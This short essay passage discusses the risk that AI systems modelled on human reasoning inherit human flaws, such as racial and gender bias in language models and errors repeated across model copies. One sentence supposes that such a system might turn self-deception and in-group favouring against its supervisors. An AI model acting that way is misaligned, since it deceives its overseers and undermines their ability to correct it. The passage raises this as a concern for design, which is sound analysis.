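A system that matches people more closely can also reproduce their mistakes. Wynn and colleagues cite research that found racial and gender biases in language models, and note that some training reduces offensive outputs but leaves the biases in place. A system that judged job applicants as people do might need less explanation, but it could pass over the same good candidates that people do.

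Mistakes may also do more damage in a machine, because copies of one model will tend to make the same error, whereas managers with different prejudices will sometimes correct one another. People are prone to self-deception and to favouring their own group, and a system that had learned to reason as they do might turn those habits against its supervisors. Designers therefore have to decide which parts of human thinking to leave out, but people disagree about which parts of a concept such as fairness are mistakes.
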